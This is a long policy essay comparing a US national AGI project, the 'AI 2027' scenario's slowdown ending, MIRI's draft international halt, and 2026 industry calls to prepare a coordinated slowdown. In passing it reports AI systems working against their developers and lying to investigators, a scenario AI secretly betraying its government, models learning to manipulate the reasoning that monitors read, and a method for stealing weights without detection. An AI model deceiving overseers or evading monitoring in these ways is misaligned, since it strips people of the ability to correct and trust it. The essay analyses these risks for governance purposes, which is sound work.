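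Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up better than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his dated predictions more convincing on compute and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that Washington has loosened export controls when Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but as of December 2026 the leading American developers are still separate competitors. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project runs to 2028, so he could still be right.

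*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts most of his premises, including that enough investment will produce AGI and that armed forces will need it, but denies that a government takeover follows. So far the evidence favours this objection. AI has become far more capable since 2024, and the US government has not taken over the companies.

### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

Aschenbrenner hopes for a two-year lead. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the US government takes control late, with a lead of about two months. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and DeepCent leads the Chinese national project. The race continues in one ending, and the Americans slow down in the other. Its authors prefer the slowdown but recommend neither ending as a plan, and they think the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

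1. In September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. The safety team finds signs that it is working against the company and asks to suspend it. Managers hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.
2. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down.
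3. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and have Agent-4 shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.
4. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%.
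5. By December, the lead is gone. China wants a mutual slowdown, but neither side trusts the other to keep an agreement, and they sign nothing.
6. OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent and slowly moves ahead again. It builds superintelligence in April 2028. In July, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty, and the two countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. (The Chinese system is misaligned and secretly betrays its own government in the bargain.)

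OpenBrain uses up its entire two-month lead and recovers only because the government can give it other companies' chips. In this story, a reserve of compute matters more than the lead. OpenBrain is also able to slow down only once. When it builds its superintelligence in April, some people beg for more time to check it, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind.

Progress first fell behind the scenario's technical forecasts, then partly caught up. In January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the forecasters expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034. They had given their forecasts an overall score of 65%, but a critic at Second Thoughts objected that this mostly reflected measures such as benchmark results and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI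 gave to actual work was only 17% of what they had predicted. The forecasters replied that company revenue, once at 80% of the predicted level, had since passed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the scenario, also credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. By November the group again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

The political part of the scenario remains untested, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors now favor a quite different course. In Axios' *First look* (2026), they call for a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly. Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work, whereas Aschenbrenner would keep the same research secret.

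### What makes a lead spendable

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. In *AI 2027*, the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 fill about 2.5 terabytes. Chinese agents use an insider's access to copy about 4% of them from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in network traffic, and finish within two hours. Before the theft, DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Half a year after it, DeepCent is two months behind, despite having far less compute.

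A theft during a pause would be worse. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and pauses for six. If nothing leaks, it is still six months ahead when it resumes. But if China steals the weights on the first day and takes a month to get the model running, it catches up after that month and can be five months ahead by the end of the pause. Holding a finished model unused for longer also gives spies more time to steal it.

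Methods are even harder to protect, because people carry them in their heads. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the most important ones in an hour-long call. In *AI 2027*, one spy keeps passing them to Beijing after the company has secured its weights, until the government resorts to wiretapping employees. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that all the frontier developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already has spies inside them. If so, officials can't assume that a measured lead would survive a pause.

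Officials would also have to know how large the lead is. Barnett and Scher list measuring it among the most important open research questions. If their best estimate is six months but the lead could be as short as two, a four-month pause might put China in front, so a cautious government would pause for no more than two months. Better intelligence about China would let the government safely pause for longer without any American company having to speed up.

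Government authority over several companies matters because the leading company's nearest rival may also be American. *AI 2027* places OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, so a pause by OpenBrain alone would soon benefit them. Fortune (2026) reports that developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time, because none can credibly slow down alone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. It is easier for companies to take these positions before a government asks any of them to stop.

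Finally, someone must be willing to stop. In the scenario, two changed votes on the Oversight Committee would have defeated the slowdown, and the committee might never have voted without the leak. Earlier, as the government tightens security, employees who sympathise with AI safety are sidelined or fired for fear they might become whistleblowers. The strict secrecy that protects the lead can therefore also remove the people most likely to insist on using it to stop.

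### Acting too early and acting too late

Aschenbrenner thinks that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early. A couple of years would give officials time to improve security, learn about AI and turn rival companies into one working organisation. But the best evidence that the project is needed may not exist until those years have passed.

An early government takeover could damage the companies whose lead it was meant to protect. In *AI 2027*, the President considers nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, but advisers from the technology industry tell him that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for stricter security requirements, and China steals Agent-2 before they take effect. The advisers have an obvious interest in his decision, but a forced merger could set work back by months and drive out good researchers.

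Early rules might also be the wrong ones. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that the United States will be unable to control the pace of automated AI research unless it prepares now. But IFP, the think tank behind the proposals, isn't sure that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks, partly because the government might regulate badly. It therefore favours policies that would be useful even if the feared risks never appeared. It adds that AI might still improve much faster than today even if its pace were deliberately controlled.

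The third danger is that China responds with a project of its own. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argued in early 2025 that the Chinese government treated AI as one priority among many, seemed mostly interested in specific applications and showed little eagerness to race. If that is still true, an American project to win a decisive advantage could start the race it was meant to respond to, much as the Manhattan Project led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. Supporters reply that China will race anyway. In *AI 2027*, China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026, before the United States does anything similar, though that is only a scenario.

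The history of the atomic bomb also suggests that waiting is risky. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but after months of delay officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort did not begin until that December. The physicist Leo Szilard thought the delays had set the project back by at least a year. The United States still built the bomb first, which shows that a country can start late and still finish first if its rival is also slow.

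Officials could have much less time to catch up with AI. By September 2027 in the scenario, Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 times as fast as they would without AI. The government had earlier given staff two months to get security clearances. Unless the research ran into its limits first, two months at Agent-4's speed would bring more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and officials who arrived then would be learning about systems that had already been replaced.

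They might also find the companies hard to direct. OpenBrain already has the President's support when its American competitors ask for rules to slow it down in July 2027. By October, Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, so the people investigating it depend on it. A real incident in 2026 suggests that even developers can be slow to notice what their systems are doing. Fortune reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own internal testing.

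*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's capacity to regulate competently later. This is cheap and alarms China less than a crash programme would. It also reduces the harm from acting at the wrong time, but officials must still decide when to regulate, probably on disputed evidence and against the advice of companies with a lot of money at stake.

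### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher's paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares a national project with three alternatives. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge. Under "Threat of Sabotage", great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher's ratings of each scenario's risks are below. "Bad lock-in" means a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

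| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which follow mainly from their general descriptions of the scenarios, and the authors openly favour a halt. Their reasons matter more than the labels. A successful project must do seven things:

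- keep its lead over other countries;
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists;
- avoid war;
- overcome any limits in hardware or software;
- avoid building a misaligned system that escapes control;
- turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage;
- prevent an authoritarian seizure of power.

If each step had an 80% chance of success and the chances were independent, the project would have about a 21% chance of success. At 95% each, it would have about a 70% chance. These percentages are only illustrations, and the chances are not independent, since a longer lead, for instance, leaves more time for alignment. But the calculation shows why someone can be fairly optimistic about every step and still think the whole plan is dangerous.

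Some of the seven aims also conflict. Threat of Sabotage is stable only if each country can see what the other is building and can disrupt it in time. The tight security that lets the US use its lead to slow down would leave China knowing less about an American project and with fewer ways to slow it short of a military attack. Stronger security could therefore lower the risk of theft while raising the risk of war.

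Barnett and Scher do see one advantage in the project. Its leaders could switch to a halt if they concluded that further work was too dangerous, and much of the project's work on preventing proliferation would still be useful. However, Barnett and Scher don't claim to know how the leaders would recognise that they had reached that point. A halt of this kind would also leave one country with enormous power over the rest.

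### Who would control the project

A government that can stop every American developer can also decide whom the most powerful systems obey. *AI 2027* describes two ways a few people could abuse this power. They could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and have it pass that loyalty on to its successors. Or a president could use his formal authority to put himself at the top of the AI's chain of command, then rely on an obedient automated army. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that even in the hopeful ending, power passes by default to a small group of technology oligarchs and executive-branch officials, a result it calls "technofeudalism".

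Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse. He argues that the US military could already seize power, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive. But officers' refusal restrains a government only while it needs human soldiers. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army would no longer need to fear coups or popular rebellions, and the same would be true of an American president with such an army.

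A project could build in some protection. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* lets all its members read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so that none can secretly get its help against the others. It also forbids the AI to help with unapproved changes to its successors' goals. *AI 2027* suggests training military systems to obey the law and to stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, likewise assumes that the government has taken direct control, and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks. These safeguards need to be in place before anyone can use superintelligence against them, which is another reason to prepare early.

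Other supporters of government control want something lighter than nationalisation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability. Regulators could do this while the companies stayed private and separate, which would concentrate less power and probably look less threatening to Beijing. But spies would have several companies to target instead of one. The leading company would also lack the reserve of compute that saved OpenBrain, unless the government could still give it its competitors' compute in an emergency.

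*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to spread control across countries. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together in a public–private partnership. An international agency would monitor each country's domestic rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Aschenbrenner also wants allies in his project. He cites the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. A similar promise for superintelligence would give at least one foreign government a veto that a president could not simply overrule, but it would slow decisions in a crisis.

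## The case for an international halt before superintelligence is built

A government with a long lead and full control over its companies might pause for a year and still not know how to align a superintelligence. Supporters of an international halt think this is the likely result. They want every country to stop work that leads towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

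### If nobody can align it

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement it proposes, the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods is catastrophe, whoever builds it. Developers don't write a model's goals by hand. An automated process adjusts the model's weights until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read those weights well enough to say how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that companies haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from persuading a model to bypass its safeguards, and expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. If they are right, an American superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese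 one, so the US would gain nothing by winning the race.

Scher and colleagues also make an argument for a halt that requires less pessimism. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for instance in the nuclear industry. But a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that somebody ends up with a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone, and then it matters a great deal who that is. People who put the risk at only 10% therefore still have reason to fear a Chinese victory, and will probably support a halt only if it binds China too.

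Both arguments require the halt to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under a US–China agreement without global enforcement, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates of how long others need to reach today's frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

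### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand for a prohibition has support well beyond MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 700 signatories, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The statement's page later showed 71,390 signatures, while another page on the institute's site gives 134,015.

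The signatories come from across American politics and beyond. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Their support doesn't guarantee that the companies will change course. In March 2023 the same institute called for a six-month pause in AI training, and Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

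The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would enforce the prohibition. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes it as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. A signature is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular treaty.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll with a similar result. Only 5% in the institute's poll supported the present course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concludes from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because someone can want more regulation and still want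 America to build it first.

### What the draft agreement would do

A month after the statement, Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published a fifteen-article draft of such a prohibition. Any country could join, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that tracks chips and checks training runs. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

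The proposal would ideally limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. It therefore limits the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could keep without monitoring.

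| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list | 7 days to 2 years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Over 10 weeks |

The ban's limit on training compute is below what good models from 2025 used. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could continue to use these models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale unless the technical body granted an exemption for safety tests, medical technology or similar work.

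Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect few individuals. Owners of larger clusters would have to move them to declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. They would still own the chips and could run existing models on them while inspectors watched for forbidden training. One way to prevent such training is to connect the chips with cables that are too slow for it but fast enough to run existing models. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

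Some chips would probably escape detection. According to the paper, intelligence services can find clusters of 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they can find clusters of 1,000, and those below 100 would probably be quite difficult to find. On the paper's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 12 days. The agreement can tolerate a few such violations only if models trained with that much compute are harmless, which depends on how good the training methods are.

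The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Each country would enforce these rules at home. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

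A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection. If the council approved, the suspected country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. Penalties would start with closer monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

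The same threat applies to countries that never join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, while countries that joined could keep using AI under supervision. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

The halt has no fixed end date. Possible conditions for ending it include a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor.

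### Why a later halt would be harder

In the earlier calculation, negotiators had until month A + L if the leader stopped at the dangerous capability. Supporters of a halt don't want to rely on the extra L months, because they doubt that the leader would recognise the threshold in time and they want to stop before anyone has trained the dangerous system. So their deadline is month A. In that example, the agreement came 12 months after this deadline, or 20 months after it when US progress was faster.

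Slower American progress would give negotiators a little more time, but not enough. In the starting example, China reaches the dangerous capability in month 30 even if the US stops entirely, unless China had been relying on American discoveries. An agreement will come in time only if China also slows down or the negotiators finish sooner.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with small steps that governments might accept before they are ready for a halt. The United States and China could first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They could then exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would test inspection methods before imposing the full limits. Each step would leave less to negotiate later, which shortens N, although verification alone may take years to build.

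Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in a week. The limit of 16 chips would already have to drop to about five to give the same protection as in November 2025. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design alone may have cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

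Waiting could also make it necessary for inspectors to monitor how people use finished models. At present, they could concentrate on training, which is easier to detect. That would no longer be enough if finished models could do much of the research that produces better AI. The authors judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose this problem, but that judgement already looks dated because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

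### What happens when the halt ends

Critics worry that a halt would make AI more dangerous later. If the halt stops developers from training larger models but factories keep making chips, unused computing power, known as hardware overhang, will accumulate. When the agreement ends or collapses, developers can use it all at once, and AI may improve far more suddenly than it would have without a halt.

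Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal in the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 collapsed. The plan pauses software progress in about 2030 but lets compute keep growing, to about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and might take a day if it collapsed in 2040.

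MIRI's draft would build up much less overhang, because it bans research on better chips and lets the council limit how many chips factories make. Five more years of growth at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year would make the world's stock of AI compute about 390 times as large and, by the fivefold rule, an intelligence explosion about 65 times as fast. If the council held growth to 10% a year, the stock would be 1.6 times as large and the explosion 1.4 times as fast. But the draft says only that the council "may" impose a production limit, and chipmakers would surely lobby against one. Supporters of a halt who take overhang seriously should make the limit compulsory.

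The compute that builds up during a pause might even reduce risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its compute grows and then catches up quickly. In the model, some danger comes from the time spent with a dangerous system and some from each step to a more capable one. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total exposure to risk during the wait but subtracts 0.201 afterwards, because the lab passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total, because the lab is then waiting with a more dangerous system. The result supports pausing early, but it depends on the assumption that doubling the speed no more than doubles the danger per month. If danger rises faster than speed, catching up quickly could be worse than never having paused. The model also covers a single laboratory, and the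 pause in this example lasts only a year, so it is weak evidence about a worldwide halt of several decades.

Even if the stock of chips stopped growing, a country could use the existing ones to break the agreement quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the chips and factories were dismantled, a violator would have to spend perhaps a decade or more rebuilding. They chose to leave the chips in use so that people could keep benefiting from current AI and governments would be more likely to agree.

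### Whether governments can stop research

Ideas are much harder to restrict than chips. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because better algorithms would eventually make the limits on compute useless. They hope to keep track of the people most critical to frontier development, who may number a few hundred of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. Governments could also offer these people other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not sell their skills abroad.

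This would probably prevent large secret projects, which need many people and a lot of hardware. It would work less well against a few researchers looking for an entirely different way to build AI on ordinary computers. The research ban most needs to prevent the discovery of a method that needs far less compute, and the paper admits that its agreement would not survive that discovery.

The ban might slow alignment research too. Some researchers want to study more capable models and eventually use them to do much of the safety work. Anthropic is working towards this, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was before the company disbanded it. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI might not be able to solve the problem and might not be trustworthy enough to try. A more capable system would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous. Nobody knows whether any level of AI would be both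 capable enough to help and safe enough to use. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would largely prevent researchers from finding out, though the exemption for safety tests might allow some experiments.

### Abuse of power and lost benefits

Officials who could monitor data centres, question scientists and forbid lines of research could use those powers for other purposes. Critics also have reason to worry that the Chinese government would hold a veto over a worldwide body. The plan's proponents accept that it creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit the risk in their own plan, the proponents would define the new powers narrowly and make their use transparent.

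Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks that aligned superintelligence is possible and fairly close. If nobody can align it, nobody will gain that power over others. If superintelligence is fifty years away, governments would acquire new surveillance powers now to prevent a distant danger. The veto does stop the American and Chinese governments from turning the technical body against each other's people, but it doesn't protect smaller countries, which would have no vote on the council and whose data centres other members could attack.

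The benefits lost during a halt are hard to measure. Existing AI services and work on specialised tools would continue, and several signatories of the statement say these tools are all that medicine and science need. But a general model trained next year might find treatments that specialised tools would miss, and some patients who needed them would die before the halt ended. The authors think even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, though they want governments to prepare for a much longer one. The delay is clearly worth it for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but probably not for someone who puts it at one in a million.

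### The incentive to cheat

Countries might all be better off if everyone stopped, but each might still gain by secretly continuing while the others kept their word. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a moratorium by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreement that China also kept would avoid this. The paper itself argues that under some conditions a halt serves each country's own interest, so none would want to cheat.

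Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence even if it could do so undetected, because it would be among the victims. That incentive protects the agreement only while both governments believe that superintelligence would escape control. A new president or a new Chinese leadership might decide that the scientists had been too pessimistic, or that their own country had solved alignment in secret. The halt would have to survive many such changes over several decades.

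The draft's rules are weakest between the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look very suspicious, and each country could still use its own spies and satellites. But a country convinced of a violation would have few options beyond sanctions and sabotage, because bombing the other's data centres could start a nuclear war.

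The precedents offered for the proposal's threat of force are the airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In both cases, stronger powers attacked a country without nuclear weapons. North Korea, by contrast, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, the speaker says only that governments have done similar things before, not that this one would be easy. The precedents give some reason to think that the United States and China could impose a halt on smaller countries, but not that either could impose one on the other.

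## The case for preparing a coordinated slowdown without starting one

In 2026 the leading American AI companies and many of their employees called for preparing a coordinated slowdown, a smaller step than an international halt. The companies would keep developing more capable models while they and their governments built the means to slow down together if they ever needed to.

### What the companies and their staff asked for

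Anthropic set out its version on 4 June, in its paper on recursive self-improvement. If developers had a way to check on one another, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier did the same. A meaningful pause would have to meet these conditions:

- Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
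- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic expects this to be harder to police than past arms control. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the equipment has many other uses, and a developer that secretly kept going could take the lead. The first condition also means that no single company could bring about a pause, since the second country would in practice have to be China.

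Four days later *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. The memo's first goal is an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI thinks may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. OpenAI was therefore working towards the development most likely to make a slowdown necessary. On 1 July Altman proposed a US-led forum to set standards. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology as an incentive to join.

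On 28 July, employees of rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

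The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 90 more people had signed by the next day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a thezvi blog post that reprints the statement, includes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. By that count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was absent from the signatories.

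OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement their employees had signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. The signatories disagreed about what should come next. One OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

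By September Pachocki had gone further. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety bars, meaning standards that a developer must meet before it continues. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. This comes close to asking companies to start slowing down before the arrangements for a coordinated slowdown are ready.

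One of his reasons was that OpenAI was losing its main way of checking its models. It monitors the steps its reasoning models write out before they answer, looking for signs of bad intentions. But newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published three days after the essay, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to working on standards with other developers "with or without government support".

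### Why they would not slow down at once

The companies' main reason is that a pause by one of them would achieve little. Anthropic says it could stop immediately, but that this would only change which company led.

They also think that better models help with safety. Pachocki points out that past advances in alignment came out of general AI progress, and that monitoring written reasoning was impossible before reasoning models existed. Anthropic cites an April 2026 experiment on how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly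 to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

If AI systems can do this kind of work, a month of pause will be more useful later than it is now, because better assistants will be available. One reader whom thezvi quotes came to support slowing down for this reason. He wrote that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would have changed nothing, but that agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew so much that six extra months might now be decisive. This supports saving the pause for later only if somebody can tell when the time to use it has come, and Pachocki's account of fading oversight suggests that this is getting harder.

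Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for speed is defence, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, and have limited time to prepare. But he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Preparation is an attempt to shorten N, the wait for an agreement in the earlier sum, without slowing anyone down. Suppose an agreement takes 36 months of work and governments decide to seek one only in month 12, perhaps after an accident. If nobody has prepared, the agreement is ready in month 48, which is 18 months after the deadline in the starting example. If engineers and diplomats have already done a third of the work, it is ready in month 36. To meet the deadline of month 30, they would have to finish half the work in the first 12 months, before any government had decided to slow down. Even that deadline assumes that the leader stops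 when it reaches the dangerous capability in month 24, which the companies have promised to do only under certain conditions.

### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

Anthropic once seemed to promise that it would stop even if other companies did not. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

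*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI, explains the company's reasons. The total risk depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

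Anthropic's promise to pause was always weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have read the old one as a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

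Anthropic has replaced the promise with a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards but will adopt some stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, so a bigger lead might make it more careful.

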